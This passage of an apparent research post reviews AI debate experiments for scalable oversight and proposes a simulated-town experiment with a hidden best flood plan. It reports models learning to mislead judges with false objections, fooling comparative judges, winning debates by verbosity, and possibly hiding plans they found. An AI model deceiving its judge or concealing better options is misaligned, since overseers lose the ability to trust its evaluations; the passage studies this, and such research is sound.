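Debate raised the model's best accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but the model kept that accuracy as training continued, while the version without Bob got worse. Bob's criticisms also needed a word limit, because without one he learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar training experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions in that experiment improved, but the critic learned to mislead the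 judge with false objections.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two of the model's solutions and rewarding whichever it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. Instead, the model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This was a preliminary test with no debate between the solutions, but it is a reason to doubt that comparing two plans is enough to protect a judge from being fooled.

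### What remains untested

| Experiment | Who supplied the options | Right answer always available? | Could a debater add an option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Researchers, ten labels | Yes | No |
| *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* | Researchers, ten labels | Yes | No, but Bob could name any of the ten |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues | Researchers, two answers | Yes | No |
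| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Researchers, two answers | Yes | No |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Researchers, two statements | Yes | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Existing collections, two positions | No agreed right answer | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | The proposer | No | The proposer only |
| Arcadia Alignment | The proposer, 50 attempts | Not guaranteed | The proposer only |
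| Kenton and colleagues | Alice | No | Alice only |

None of these experiments let both debaters propose anything they liked while the researchers knew of a good option to look for. The models in the Hunger Game Debate experiment wrote their own research proposals, but nobody knew which proposal was best or whether the models had left out a better one.

The experiments therefore do not show how often a second debater finds a better plan than the first, how often it reveals that plan, or whether the judge then accepts it. They also do not show whether training on such debates teaches Alice to open with better plans.

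### An experiment with a hidden best option

Researchers could test this with a simulated town. Suppose a flood plan has six decisions with ten choices each, which gives a million plans. A computer can score all of them from 0 to 100 in advance, so the researchers would know which is best. They could design the town so that the best plan combines several unusual choices and nobody can reach it by improving an ordinary plan one step at a time.

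The debaters would read a description of the town and could privately test 200 plans between them. Random testing would find the best plan only once in 5,000 attempts, so the description should contain clues, such as cheap farmland upstream. The judge would read the debate and could test two plans.

The researchers could then compare consultancy, criticism only, optional counterproposals and compulsory counterproposals. The single system in consultancy should get all 200 tests, because otherwise debate might look better only because two systems can search more than one can. Arcadia Alignment ran a similar check, giving the proposer extra thinking time, and found that debate still did better on programming and puzzles but not on mathematical proofs.

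The main measure would be how often the judge ends up with a plan within five points of the best. It is the product of three rates:

P(success) = P(found) × P(named, if found) × P(accepted, if named).

Suppose the debaters find such a plan in 60% of towns, name it in half of those, and persuade the judge 80% of the time when they name it. The success rate is 24%, and the format needs to give debaters better incentives to name the plans they find. Another format with the same 80% persuasion rate could also reach 24% if its debaters always named the plan but found one in only 30% of towns, in which case it would need better search instead.

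Records of the private tests would show what the debaters had found. A debater that wanted to hide a plan might avoid testing it, so in some towns the researchers should tell one debater the best plan and see whether it comes up in the debate. In other towns, Alice's first proposal or doing nothing should already be the best choice, to show how often Bob talks the judge into something worse.

The comparison should be repeated after training, using new towns and looking only at Alice's opening proposal. About 360 towns per format would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40%.

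Even a million plans is a finite list, so to test an open-ended set, researchers could ask debaters for the fastest program that solves a problem, while hiding an unpublished program much faster than the published ones. The debaters could write any program, and a computer could time each one. The researchers would know that a better option existed without knowing the best one, and a debater might sometimes beat the hidden program.
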